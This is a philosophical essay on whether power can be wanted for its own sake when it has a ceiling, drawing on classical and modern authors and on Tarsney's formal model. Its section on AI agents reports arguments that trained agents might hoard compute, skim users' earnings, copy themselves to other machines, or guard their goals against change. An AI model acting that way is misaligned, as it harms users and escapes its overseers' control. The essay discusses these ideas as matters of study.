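# Can power be pursued for its own sake when there is a limit to how much can be had?

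## What it means to want power for its own sake

Power, in the broad sense, is the ability to bring about outcomes. Most people who seek it want it for something else, such as passing a law or protecting a family. Some people, and perhaps some artificial agents, may want it for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about whether such a desire makes sense and whether anything good comes of satisfying it.

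An agent that wants only power might gain more every year until it can bring about anything possible and there is no more to get. It may then have everything it wanted, or it may have lost what it wanted, if that was to keep gaining power. The answer depends on what "power", "for its own sake" and "no more to get" mean, and all three phrases are ambiguous.

### Ability to act, and power over people

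Political theorists have long disagreed about how to define power. Some mean power over others. The sociologist Max Weber called power the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance". For the political scientist Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Others mean a capacity to act, whether or not it affects anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) places both Thomas Hobbes and the political theorist Hanna Pitkin in this second group. Pitkin pointed out that the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which are related to the English word, both mean "to be able".

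From here on, "power" has the capacity sense, which is the wider one. In one version of it, from Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it comes about. Power over other people is then one kind of ability, the ability to impose one's will on them. Amy Allen takes this view, as does Steven Lukes in his later work. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg reject it, holding that power to act and power over people are different concepts that no single account should merge. Their objection has some force here, because a hermit who learns to farm gains ability without dominating anyone, and it is far from obvious that a person who craves domination wants more of what the hermit has. An argument about the desire for ability may therefore fail for the desire to dominate, or the reverse.

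Lukes adds that power is a potentiality "that may never be actualized". An agent can hold power for a lifetime without using it, so wanting to have power differs from wanting to exercise it. Hobbes defined a person's power as his present means to "some future apparent Good". If power is a means by definition, wanting it for its own sake sounds like wanting a means to nothing. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, avoids this problem by defining power without reference to any good. He treats it as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, and how much of it an agent has does not depend on which outcomes the agent likes.

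Hannah Arendt treated power as an end in itself, but by power she meant people's ability to act together, which a single agent could not accumulate. She thought this power vanishes when the people disperse.

### Ends, means and utility functions

A terminal (or "final") goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) observes that people usually gather far more resources than they need to live, and that they use much of this wealth instrumentally, to gain status, friends and influence. Bostrom also argues for the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any terminal goal. An intelligent AI could, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. If he is right, intelligence alone would not keep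 an agent from having power as its terminal goal.

An agent that wants power in order to make paperclips and an agent that wants power for its own sake can behave alike for a very long time. Both may begin by gathering resources and removing threats. The claim that agents with very different terminal goals would all pursue power as a means is called instrumental convergence, and Tarsney finds some truth in it. The two agents' behavior differs at the ceiling, the greatest amount of power an agent could attain. There the paperclip maker starts to use what it has gathered to make paperclips, while the other agent has no further goal to use it for.

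In ethics, "for its own sake" can also describe what a thing is worth, rather than what anyone wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) discuss a proposal to separate those two phrases, so that a thing has intrinsic value if its value depends on its internal properties, and final value if it is valuable as an end. The distinction is useful for power because being the most powerful person in the room depends on who else is there, yet someone could still value it as an end. However, something can be an agent's terminal goal without having either kind of value.

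Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares options by expected utility, multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding up the results. The function is bounded if there is a limit to how high or low its numbers can go. Tarsney works with a finite list of outcomes, so his utility functions are all bounded, and he scales them to run from 0 to 1.

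A goal is satiable if a limited amount of the thing wanted satisfies it fully and more adds nothing. This is a narrower condition than having a bounded utility function. Suppose an agent assigns utility 1/2 to one unit of power, 3/4 to two units, 7/8 to three, and so on, halving the distance to 1 each time. Its utility function is bounded, but every further unit is an improvement, so the agent never has enough. An agent that assigns utility 1 to three units and to any larger amount has a satiable goal.

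Tarsney assigns utilities to final outcomes, but an agent has power at the positions it passes through on the way to them. His model can therefore represent a desire for power for its own sake only if the description of each outcome includes how much power the agent has held. The descriptions can omit this for an agent that only wants to make paperclips.

### Six goals under one name

Suppose power is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, with 100 as the most an agent can have. At least six different agents could then be said to want power for its own sake.

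| The agent wants | Its utility function gives a higher number to |
|---|---|
| to reach a set level, say 60 | any course of events in which it reaches 60; reaching 100 is no better |
| as much power as possible | a higher peak |
| to hold power as long as possible | more years at or above some level |
| always to be gaining power | more years in which its power grows |
| to rank above others | having more than every rival, even if only 10 against 9 |
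| to overcome resistance | more opposition, or harder opposition, met and beaten |

Agents that want power for its own sake can have different goals, and these can favor different lives. Suppose one ruler starts with 10 units of power, fights her way up to 90 over thirty years, and then dies. Another inherits 90 and keeps it for thirty years without a challenge. An agent that wants to reach 60, or to reach the highest peak, has no reason to prefer either life. One that wants to hold great power for as long as possible would choose the second, while one that wants to keep gaining power or to overcome resistance would choose the first. An agent that cares about rank would need to know how much power everyone else had.

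The wish to overcome resistance is the least familiar of the six. The philosopher Bernard Reginster interprets Friedrich Nietzsche's "will to power" as a desire for the activity of overcoming resistance. Someone with this desire would be disappointed to meet no resistance, whereas in Weber's definition resistance is only an obstacle that a powerful person can get past.

Actual desires for power are presumably mixed. A politician may want both high office and a long tenure, in which case she has to decide how much of one she would trade for the other, such as whether ten years at a power level of 80 are better than five years at 100.

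### Three kinds of ceiling

An agent that cares about rank can rise no higher than first place, however little power first place carries. It can lose that position without losing any ability if a rival overtakes it.

The resources an agent can reach set a physical limit on its power. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent agent without rivals that sends out self-reproducing probes to settle one region of space after another, until the accelerating expansion of the universe has carried everything else out of reach. The limit may be much lower for an agent that starts late, since competitors may already hold the resources it could have reached.

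Tarsney's absolute power is another kind of limit, which comes from the nature of probability. He defines it as the ability to bring about any possible outcome with certainty. Suppose a town will put a park, a school or a block of flats on an empty plot. A lottery, in the technical sense, assigns probabilities to these three outcomes that add up to 1. The possible lotteries form a triangle, in which each corner represents the certainty of one outcome and the middle point gives each outcome one chance in three. An agent's power is the set of lotteries it can choose from.

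- A resident without influence who expects each outcome with probability 1/3 has a single point, the middle, and can do nothing to leave it.
- A councillor can raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/4, which leaves 1/8 for each of the others. She can also decide by a coin or a die which outcome to back, and that gives her every mixture of the three lotteries. Her set is a smaller triangle inside the large one.
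- The owner of the plot can make certain of the park or of the school, but has no way to get the flats built. His set is one edge of the large triangle.
- An agent that can make certain of any of the three outcomes has all three corners and, by randomizing, everything between them.

The agent that can bring about any lottery in the triangle has absolute power over the plot. No probability exceeds 1, so no lottery lies outside the triangle, and the agent's power over the plot cannot increase.

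Below the ceiling, it is less clear who has more power, because neither the councillor's set nor the owner's contains the other. One measure Tarsney considers takes the highest probability an agent can give to each event and averages these over all events, where an event is any set of outcomes (such as "park or school"). Leaving out the two trivial events (that none of the three outcomes happens, and that one of them does), the resident scores 0.5, the councillor about 0.81, the owner about 0.83 and the agent with absolute power 1. But if the measure is the highest probability an agent can give to the outcome it is least able to promote, the councillor scores 0.75 and the owner 0. An agent that wants "as much power as possible" therefore has no definite goal until someone chooses a measure, although absolute power scores highest on both.

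Tarsney calls absolute power an idealization. It may be impossible to attain if the outcomes are described finely enough, or if a rational agent should never be certain about matters of fact. Whether an agent has absolute power also depends on which outcomes are listed. Adding a library to the options for the plot turns the triangle into a pyramid with four corners, and an agent that could secure only the first three outcomes then controls just one face of it.

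An agent can also reach one kind of ceiling without reaching the others. In another of Tarsney's examples, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would go along with any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, though none ranks first and each needed almost no resources. Tarsney adds that where agents want different things and will not give way, power must be at least partly rivalrous, because one agent can get its way only if the others cannot stop it.

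### What it would take to sustain the goal

The question of whether a desire for power "can be sustained" once there is no more power to get may be about consistency, guidance or worth.

Consistency is the easiest condition to meet. A preference is inconsistent if, for instance, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Nothing in the table above requires inconsistency. Even an agent that wishes for unlimited power in a limited world can rank the possible outcomes consistently, with the most power attainable at the top, although its wish can't be fulfilled.

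The six goals differ in whether and how they favour some actions over others once an agent reaches the ceiling. An agent that wants as much power as possible has nothing left to gain, but it may have a lot to lose, so it still has reason to guard its position. If that position is perfectly secure, every option that keeps it there is equally good. (Tarsney has his model agents choose at random in such ties.) An agent that wants to hold power as long as possible has reason to act as long as anything threatens its power.

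An agent that wants always to be gaining power can gain no more once it reaches the limit, unless it first gives some up. It would have done better to approach the limit slowly. If the limit is 100 and an agent that starts at 50 always gains half of what remains, its power rises to 75, then to 87.5, and keeps growing forever without reaching 100. But if a gain has to be at least 5 points to count, the agent can make at most ten gains before reaching 100.

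A goal can pass both of these tests and still not be worth pursuing. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man could plan impeccably around this preference, but Parfit still thought it irrational. Bostrom replies only that it need not be unintelligent. The agent with absolute power over the plot raises the same doubt. If it cares only about power, it has no preference between the park, the school and the flats, and it has no use for its power except to keep it.

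Philosophers disagree most sharply about whether power held for its own sake is worth having. Those who see power only as a means to living well can accept that an agent's preference for it is consistent and guides its actions, but still deny that the agent has gained anything worthwhile. Others reply that holding power can be good as an end, whether or not it is used. On Reginster's reading of Nietzsche, the good lies in overcoming opposition, so reaching a limit where none remained would be a loss. People who stress rivalry doubt that competitors ever reach such a limit, since the leader has to win first place again whenever a rival grows stronger. If an AI agent wants power for the sake of some other goal, whether it can ever have enough depends on whether that goal can be fully satisfied. The remaining disagreements are factual: how far away the limit is, whether people who gain power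 come to want less of it, and whether anyone can build an AI agent whose goal can be fully satisfied.

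## The view that power is only a means to living well

The simplest argument against wanting power for its own sake compares it with money. A banknote is worth having for what it buys, and a person who treasured banknotes without ever meaning to spend them would seem to have made a mistake. Brink (2010), in *Is it wrong to want power, just for the sake of power?*, reports that most people see power the same way. It lets them do good things for themselves or others, but it can equally let them do foolish or wicked things. Brink concludes that if power is valuable only as a means, it is inappropriate to value it for its own sake.

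That conclusion depends on power being like money, which someone who thinks power is good in itself will deny. So the common view needs an argument. One of the oldest comes from Plato, who aimed it at people who envied tyrants.

### Tyrants who do not get what they wish

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues with Polus, a young pupil of the orator Gorgias. Polus thinks that orators have the greatest power in their cities because, like despots, they can have anyone they please killed, banished or stripped of property. Socrates answers that orators and despots have the least power of anyone, because they do whatever seems best to them but practically nothing they wish.

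Socrates argues from examples that when people do one thing for the sake of another, they wish for the second thing, not the first. A patient who swallows a nasty medicine wishes for health, and a merchant who risks a sea voyage wishes for wealth. Socrates classes killing, banishing and confiscating property with walking, sitting and sailing, as acts that are neither good nor bad in themselves and that people do because they expect to be better off. A despot who has a man killed and ends up worse off has therefore done what he thought fit without getting what he wished for.

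Polus has also conceded that great power is a good thing for whoever has it, and that doing what one thinks fit without intelligence is not. Socrates concludes that a despot who misunderstands his own good has no great power, however many people he kills.

Polus could have escaped the argument by taking back his concession that power is good for whoever has it. If power is the ability to bring about outcomes, the despot plainly has a lot of it, whether or not it does him any good. But Socrates' point about wishing still applies under this definition. The despot wants to live well and is wrong about what that takes, so more power only lets him make his mistakes on a larger scale.

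This is a good argument that power without judgement can be worthless, but it does not show that nobody could wish for power itself. The patient and the merchant both act for some further end, and someone who wants power for itself is not in their position. Socrates lists wisdom, health and wealth as good rather than neutral, and does not ask what the merchant wants his wealth for. Polus might have asked why power could not go on the same list.

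Socrates then imagines himself in a crowded market with a dagger under his arm, boasting that he has a despot's power because anyone he picks out will die on the spot. Polus refuses to call this great power, because the city would certainly punish a man who used it. That reply fits the definition of power by outcomes rather well, since the man can bring about a death but not an unpunished one. The reply fails at the limit of power, because an agent with absolute power could kill without being punished.

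Socrates has a different reason, which would still apply there. He thinks that doing wrong is the greatest evil for the wrongdoer, and that a wrongdoer who goes unpunished is more wretched than one who is punished. Polus brings up Archelaus, who became king of Macedonia by murdering his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old brother, and who seems to be thriving. Socrates replies that Archelaus is wretched if he is unjust. He adds that he could not say whether even the Great King of Persia was happy without knowing "how he stands in point of education and justice".

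On this view, we cannot tell how well an agent lives from the fact that it has reached the ceiling. But the argument now depends on the claim that injustice harms the unjust, which Polus says nobody in the world believes. A person who wants power as an end need not accept that claim. The argument also does not apply to someone like the hermit who learns to farm and so gains ability without wronging anyone.

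### Means that lose their limit

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book I, chapter 5), Aristotle reviews the lives that people take to be best. He dismisses the life of money-making because wealth is merely useful and people want it for the sake of something else. He finds honour, the usual aim of political life, too superficial because it depends more on those who give it than on the person who gets it. One could say the same of power over people, which lasts only as long as they obey, but it is harder to say of power in the sense of general ability.

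In the *Politics* (book I, chapter 9), Aristotle explains why some people want wealth without end. He thinks people pursue an end without limit but pursue the means only as far as the end requires. A doctor, for example, wants as much health for the patient as possible, but there is a right quantity of the drug. Similarly, a household needs only as much food and equipment as its way of life requires. Traders who make coin itself their end have nothing outside it to determine how much is enough, so they go on accumulating. Aristotle thinks they are serious about living but have neglected living well, and that because their desires are unlimited, they want unlimited means of satisfying them. He also recalls the legend of Midas, who could starve despite all his gold.

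A ruler who wants power only to keep the peace needs a certain number of soldiers, and any more are just an expense. That ruler would stop long before reaching the limit on how much power can be had. A ruler who wants power for its own sake has no such number, so she stops only when there is no more to get, and even then she may want more.

The pattern Aristotle describes is common, but less inevitable than he makes it sound. A terminal goal can have a built-in limit, as with the agent that wants only to reach a power level of 60. Conversely, a doctor who wants to save as many lives as possible wants hospitals and money only as means, yet she could always use more of them. Treating power as a means therefore keeps the desire for it modest only if the end is modest too.

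In the tenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defines power as present means to some future apparent good. Unlike Socrates, he requires only that the good be apparent, so a despot who is wrong about his own good can have as much power as one who is right. Hobbes distinguishes natural powers, such as strength, prudence and eloquence, from instrumental ones, such as riches, reputation and friends, which people use to acquire more power. Many of these powers are means to other means. Riches bring friends and servants if the owner is generous (a miser's riches only expose him to envy), and friends bring protection. Even a reputation for power is power, because people who need protection attach themselves to whoever has it. Hobbes therefore compares the growth of power to the motion of a heavy body, which moves faster the further it travels.

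A person could follow that chain of means for a lifetime and only ever reach another means. For Hobbes, the chain still has to lead to some good, and the value of power varies with the need for it. He equates a man's worth with his price, meaning what others would give for the use of his power. An able general is worth much more in war than in peace, while a learned and honest judge is worth most in peacetime.

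Suppose an agent had reached the limit of power and could bring about any outcome, but saw no good in any of them. By Hobbes's definition it would have no power, because its means would not serve any future good. That is hard to accept of an agent that could destroy a city at will, and it is a reason to define power by the outcomes an agent can bring about instead. Hobbes himself expected people to keep seeking power until they died, but largely because they could not otherwise secure what they already have against rivals.

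### Pyrrhus and Cineas

The best-known attack on the pursuit of power for its own sake is a conversation in Plutarch's *Life of Pyrrhus*. Pyrrhus, the king of Epirus in north-western Greece, was preparing to invade Italy when his adviser Cineas asked what they would do after beating the Romans. Pyrrhus said they would take all of Italy, then Sicily, then Libya and Carthage, and would then be powerful enough to recover Macedonia and rule Greece. Cineas asked what they would do after that. Pyrrhus said they would relax, drink every day and enjoy one another's conversation. Cineas asked what was stopping them from doing that now, since they already had at hand what they hoped to gain through bloodshed and danger.

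Cineas assumes that Pyrrhus ultimately wants wine and talk, and that conquering half the known world would not improve them. Pyrrhus could have disputed the second assumption, because an evening with friends is more relaxing when no enemy is left to interrupt it.

Plutarch's ending casts doubt on the idea that Pyrrhus wanted conquest only as a means to pleasant evenings. Pyrrhus was "more troubled than he was converted". He saw what happiness he was leaving behind but could not give up his hopes. If conquest had been only a means, Cineas's question should have changed his mind. Perhaps he acted against his own better judgement. Or perhaps he wanted conquest for itself all along, and mentioned the wine because Cineas seemed to expect a further purpose. In that case Cineas has not shown that he was inconsistent, and can only ask whether conquest is worth the bloodshed. Still, it is telling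 that Pyrrhus does not mention power when he describes life with nothing left to conquer.

The French existentialist Simone de Beauvoir began her first philosophical essay, *Pyrrhus et Cinéas* (1944), with the story and sided with the king. *Beauvoir's Philosophy of Meaning in Life* (Berk 2021) reconstructs her reasons. De Beauvoir thinks human beings have no fixed essence and make themselves through their projects, so rest is not a real alternative to having projects. Even happiness and enjoyment are projects, and people who imagine paradise immediately wonder what they would do there. A project gives meaning to a life only while it is going on, which is why finishing a book can be such a let-down, and the remedy is to start another. She returned to the idea in *The Ethics of Ambiguity* (1947), where she writes that a goal must appear to the person pursuing it as "a point of departure toward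 a new act of surpassing" (quoted in LitCharts).

De Beauvoir altered the story in a way that helps her argument. Her Pyrrhus goes on through Asia Minor and Arabia as far as India, and then says only that he will rest. Plutarch's Pyrrhus looked forward to drinking and conversation, activities that two friends can keep up for years. De Beauvoir could reply that friendship is a project like any other. But then Cineas was recommending one project over another, and he may have been right that friendship was the better one.

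Pursuing one project after another may also amount to little. Berk mentions the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who suspects there is something hollow in a mere sequence of accomplishments and connects it with the midlife crisis. As Berk reads her, de Beauvoir would accept that people feel this way but deny that the feeling is justified.

De Beauvoir took Cineas's question seriously because it can be asked of any goal. *How to Read Beauvoir* (2018) uses her own essay as an example. Having decided to write it, she could ask why she should stop at an essay and not write twenty volumes. Any stopping point looks arbitrary on reflection, but a finite person who aims at something infinite will scatter her efforts. The greatest attainable power might seem to solve this problem, since it is finite and nobody can exceed it.

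De Beauvoir's remarks about God suggest why absolute power would disappoint. In the part of *Pyrrhus and Cyneas* published in English (1946), she describes an infinite God for whom "there is no interval between the project and its realization", and she doubts whether such a God can be said to will anything. Absolute power in Tarsney's sense removes the risk of failure, but a project may still take time and many steps. An agent that had reached the limit could therefore still have projects, unless gaining power had been its only one.

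In her later work de Beauvoir was less sure that people can always begin again. Mussett (2006), in *Ageing And Existentialism*, follows this change from the early essays, which describe the future as open to anyone who acts, to her long study of old age, published in 1970. In that book the future is a wall that old people feel themselves running into. At fifty-five, de Beauvoir wrote that she had always thought of her work as lying ahead and now found it behind her. She describes a future closed off by age and social neglect, but a person who had lived for conquest and completed it might recognise the feeling.

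De Beauvoir differs most from Plato on what makes a goal worth pursuing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simone de Beauvoir*, she holds that a project sets up its own end as valuable and needs no outside validation. Choosing power as an end could then be enough to give it value. But she adds two conditions, which Berk describes. A project is meaningless if it infringes other people's freedom, or if nobody else takes it up afterwards. The first condition rules out Pyrrhus's conquests, though not for the reason Cineas gave. The second would count even against a hermit whose skills die with him. An agent that controlled everything other people did would fail both, since it would have left nobody free to take up what it had done. According to *How to Read Beauvoir*, she later came to think she had got the role of other people wrong, because people never work out their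 projects alone before looking for others to endorse them.

### The circularity argument

So far the complaint against the lover of power has been that he values the wrong thing. A more ambitious argument would show that he has no definite goal. It goes like this:

1. Power is the ability to get what one wants.
2. Suppose that an agent wants power and nothing else.
3. Then what it wants is the ability to get what it wants.
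4. But what it wants is power, so it wants the ability to get the ability to get what it wants, and so on.
5. However long this phrase becomes, it never mentions an outcome that the agent could try to bring about. Nothing fixes what the agent wants.

The description of an agent that wants only power is empty rather than contradictory, because nothing determines whether the agent has power. If we suppose that it does, then it has the one thing it wants, as a powerful agent might. If we suppose that it doesn't, then it lacks the one thing it wants and is unable to get it, which is also consistent. An observer who knew everything about the agent's money and armies still could not tell which supposition was right. The sentence "This sentence is true" has the same defect, since we can consistently suppose that it is true or that it is false, and nothing makes it one or the other.

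The gap can be stated exactly in Tarsney's framework, which represents an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events whose branches end in final outcomes. The highest expected utility the agent can secure from any point in the tree is a natural measure of its ability, at that point, to get what it wants. Suppose the agent values each final outcome only by how able it is to get what it wants there. No choices remain at a final outcome, so the highest utility available is simply the utility of that outcome. The rule meant to set the agent's utilities therefore reduces to *u*(*o*) = *u*(*o*), where *u* is the utility function and *o* is the outcome. Every utility function obeys that rule, including one that favours a park over a school and one that favours the school.

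Even if the argument works, it applies only to an agent that wants nothing but power. If a woman wants power for its own sake and also wants her children to be safe, she has at least one definite want, so the ability to get what she wants is also definite.

The larger weakness is that nobody has to accept the first line. Tarsney defines power without reference to what the agent wants. The councillor with influence over the empty plot has the same power whether she prefers the park, the school or the flats, or has no preference. If she wants to be able to guarantee any one of the three, she wants something definite, and others could check whether she has it. If power is defined this way, the third line no longer follows from the first two, and the regress never starts.

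The outcomes an agent has power over must include something besides its own power. If the only possibilities were "the agent has power" and "the agent lacks power", the circularity would return. If they also include parks and schools, the agent has power over things it may not care about at all, which is odd but not circular.

Measuring power also requires deciding how to weigh outcomes. A man who can paint his gate any of a thousand shades has more options than a president who can choose between war and peace, but nobody would call the man more powerful. This is presumably because war and peace matter more, and what matters depends on what someone values. A defender of the circularity argument might object that measuring power then depends on wants other than the want for power. It does, but those wants need not be the agent's own. The weights could reflect what matters to the people affected,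 or the agent could set them arbitrarily and pursue the resulting score, which would still be a definite goal.

The circularity argument therefore does not prove that pursuing power for its own sake is incoherent. The remaining objection is that power is not worth having for its own sake, which someone with different values can reject without contradicting himself.

### Mill on means that become ends

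In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argues that people can come to want power for its own sake, and that it can then be part of their happiness. He therefore disagrees with the common view that power is only a means, even though he held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

Money is his main example. It is desirable at first only for what it will buy, but people associate it so closely with those things that many come to want it for itself. He observes that the wish to have money is often stronger than the wish to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires that money was supposed to serve fade. He thinks the same happens with power and fame, though these seem to bring some immediate pleasure of their own. Their strongest attraction is still that they help enormously in getting other things, and the association with those things makes the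 direct desire for power and fame so intense. A person who wants power in this way is happy, or thinks he would be, merely to have it, and unhappy if he fails to get it.

A defender of the means-only view could object that power is still a means here, since it produces happiness as money produces dinners. Mill would say that power has become part of the happiness. Suppose a minister has spent ten years trying to get a law passed, then learns that a rival will pass the same law tomorrow and take the decision out of her hands. She should be delighted if she wanted power only as a means to the law. But if having the decision was part of her happiness, she has lost something that the law cannot replace. Finding out how many ministers are of each kind would take experiments on why people want power.

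On Mill's account, absolute power could please a person for as long as she had it, because possession itself makes her happy and she does not need to keep gaining more. This would not work for Plutarch's Pyrrhus, who was restless with the kingdom he already had. The pleasure also might not last. If power pleases because of its association with other satisfactions, the pleasure might fade in someone who no longer had those satisfactions. Mill probably would not have expected this, since he thought that the love of money could outlive the desires that gave rise to it.

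Plato would question the words "or thinks he would be". People are often wrong about what would make them happy, and a man who craves power may be wrong too. Even if he is right about himself, Mill does not conclude that the desire is good to have. Mill says the love of money, power or fame may make a person harmful to others, which the love of virtue never does, and he tolerates such desires only until they do more harm than good to the general happiness. This condition would matter most at the ceiling of power, where nobody else can resist.

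### Frankfurt on the use of having ends

Harry Frankfurt argued in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992) that having final ends is itself useful, whereas philosophers usually explain the value of a means by the end it serves. A person who wanted nothing for its own sake would have no reason to do one thing rather than another, and would have nothing to work at. Since people need purposeful activity to live well, a final end is worth having partly because of what they do in pursuing it. In choosing what to live for, they should therefore consider the kind of life each end would give them, as well as the value of attaining it.

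By this standard, power does better than the means-only view suggests. Someone who sets out to become powerful has to learn languages or law, make allies, judge character and plan years ahead, and all of that could make for an absorbing life even if the power itself were worth nothing. Many worthier ends would keep a person less busy. But this defence is awkward for the person herself to offer, because if she pursues power only to stay occupied, she wants the occupation for its own sake and power is again a means.

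The defence also weakens as she nears the ceiling. Guarding her position may occupy her for a lifetime, but if it became perfectly secure, power would no longer be useful as an end in the way Frankfurt described. Other ends have no such limit. A violinist who loves playing can play again tomorrow however well she played today, and Pyrrhus and Cineas could have gone on talking. If an agent at the ceiling cared about something like that, it would have both a use for its power and a reason to keep acting.

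## The view that holding power can be an end in itself

In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, an official named O'Brien tortures the dissident Winston Smith and asks him why the ruling Party wants power. Winston answers that the Party rules people for their own good, and O'Brien punishes him with pain. O'Brien then explains that the Party has no interest in wealth, long life or happiness. "Power is not a means, it is an end," he says. He thinks earlier tyrannies had the same motive but lacked the courage to admit it.

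O'Brien expects the Party to hold power forever, since its members are only the cells of an immortal body. He also expects the intoxication of power to keep increasing. This increase is hard to reconcile with his claim that the Party's control over matter is already absolute, because absolute control cannot increase. When Winston objects that the Party can't control the climate and that the stars are out of reach, O'Brien replies that nothing exists outside human minds, which the Party controls. In Tarsney's terms, he makes the Party's power look absolute by reducing the set of outcomes it has to control.

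O'Brien says the Party will always have heretics to occupy it, because the more powerful it becomes, the less it will tolerate. He has spent seven years on Winston's case and looks forward to repeating the drama with other victims, generation after generation.

O'Brien may want power for its own sake even though he talks a good deal about the thrill of it. A sceptic might say that he really wants the thrill, in which case power is a means to a feeling, and a drug that produced the same feeling would do just as well. But people also feel a thrill when they get something they wanted for its own sake. Nobody thinks a father wanted his missing child back only for the joy he feels when the child comes home.

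Winston gives up arguing because he thinks he is facing a lunatic more intelligent than he is. That raises the question of whether an intelligent agent could want power for its own sake.

### Intelligence and the choice of ends

If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, O'Brien can be highly intelligent and still want power for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end, and O'Brien has plenty of that. An objector could say that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe that power for its own sake is worthless, and that this belief would make it want something else. Bostrom has several replies. One draws on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. Even if Hume was wrong, a strong enough desire could outweigh the motive the belief supplied, or an agent might be extremely intelligent without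 ever forming the belief.

Bostrom qualifies the thesis by noting that a very simple mind may be unable to have a very complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither caveat counts against power as a goal. An agent that wants power has a good reason to stay intelligent, since it would usually lose power by becoming stupid.

However, the thesis is only about which minds are possible, not how many of them want power for its own sake. Bostrom also leaves open whether a fully rational agent, as opposed to a merely intelligent one, would reject some goals. So Winston could be right that O'Brien is both highly intelligent and mad.

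Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that an agent would find a new goal once it had all the power it could get. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has reason to prevent the goal from changing. For example, a ruler who cared only about power, and who foresaw that he would prefer gardening in old age, would worry that he might then give the kingdom away.

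### How an agent might acquire the goal

Mill's explanation, that people come to love a means because they associate it with what it brings, has a counterpart for AI agents. In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argues that training could produce agents that want power for its own sake. Developers reward an agent for completing tasks, and many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money or computing capacity. Training therefore strengthens the processes inside the agent that lead it to gain power, and these may end up aiming at power for the agent itself, even when the user doesn't need it. Turner calls this outcome likely in one version of the argument and gives it "a decent chance" in another.

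The signs might be minor at first. TurnTrout imagines an agent that always reserves a little more computing capacity than it needs, "just in case", or skims some of the user's earnings into its own wallet. A more dangerous agent might copy itself to another machine and explain that this was the best way to serve the user. TurnTrout compares this with how a chatbot may learn to flatter people as well as answer them when they reward it for answers they approve of.

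The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that he saw no difference between this and an ordinary instrumental drive. He argued that an agent facing unpredictable tasks should keep some savings, just as people buy insurance, even if it cannot say what the savings are for. He added that every agent has to stop asking for reasons at some level, just as a muscle contracts in response to a nerve signal and still serves a purpose. According to a commenter's paraphrase, TurnTrout answered that the claim was about the agent as a whole, which would seek power without any larger plan.

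While more power is still useful, the two descriptions predict much the same behaviour, so Gwern has a point. Their predictions differ once more power could not help with any task the agent might be given. An agent that saves as a precaution should stop when the savings cost more than any emergency could, whereas one that wants power for its own sake would go on. TurnTrout predicts that agents will seek power in unfamiliar situations without any larger plan. Even if they do, that wouldn't show that they want power for its own sake, because a useful habit would have the same effect.

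### Half the gap every year

A simple model shows what different versions of the goal would require as power nears its limit. Suppose power runs from 0 to 1, and an agent starts with none and closes half of the remaining gap to 1 every year. After *t* years it has 1 − 1/2ᵗ.

| Year | Power at the end of the year | Gain | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 16.7% |
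| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 7.1% |
| 5 | 0.9688 | 0.0313 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 0.9844 | 0.0156 | 1.6% |

An agent that wants its power to reach 0.9 succeeds in year 4. If it instead wants its power to grow by at least 2% every year, it far exceeds that rate at first and then fails in year 6. If it had taken 0.5 in the first year and then grown by exactly 2% a year, it would have lasted another 35 years. At 0.1% a year, it would have lasted another 693. But growth at any fixed rate eventually reaches the limit.

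If the agent only wants to gain something every year, it can succeed forever, although by year 20 its annual gain is about a millionth. If a gain has to be at least 0.01 to count, the agent fails in year 7. Since many kinds of power come in whole units, such as one more soldier or vote, it is often more realistic to assume a minimum.

An agent that wants to hold power has different priorities. Suppose it values its position by multiplying its level of power by the number of years it expects to hold it. If it has 0.999 of the maximum power and a 1% risk each year of losing everything, it can expect to last 100 years. Gaining the last thousandth would increase the value of its position by 0.1%. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% would raise its expected tenure to 1,000 years and make its position ten times as valuable.

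Defence becomes the better use of effort long before power reaches 0.999. Suppose a year's effort can either close half of the gap or cut the risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, which lengthens the expected tenure by 11%. At a power level of 0.75, closing half of the gap raises the agent's power by 17%, so it should grow. At 0.875, it would gain only 7%, so it should defend what it has. Such a ruler might look content from the fourth year on because she had stopped expanding, even though she had only switched to defence because it was more useful.

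This goal also gives the agent no way to choose between some plans if it is too good at defence. If it could halve the risk every year, starting from 1%, its chance of ever losing power would be about 2% and its expected tenure would be infinite. But a plan with an even chance of losing all power tomorrow and an even chance of keeping it for ever also has an infinite expected tenure. An agent that only compared expected tenures would have no reason to prefer the safer plan. It could avoid this by valuing each year slightly less than the one before, which gives it a bounded utility function.

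### When there is no best plan

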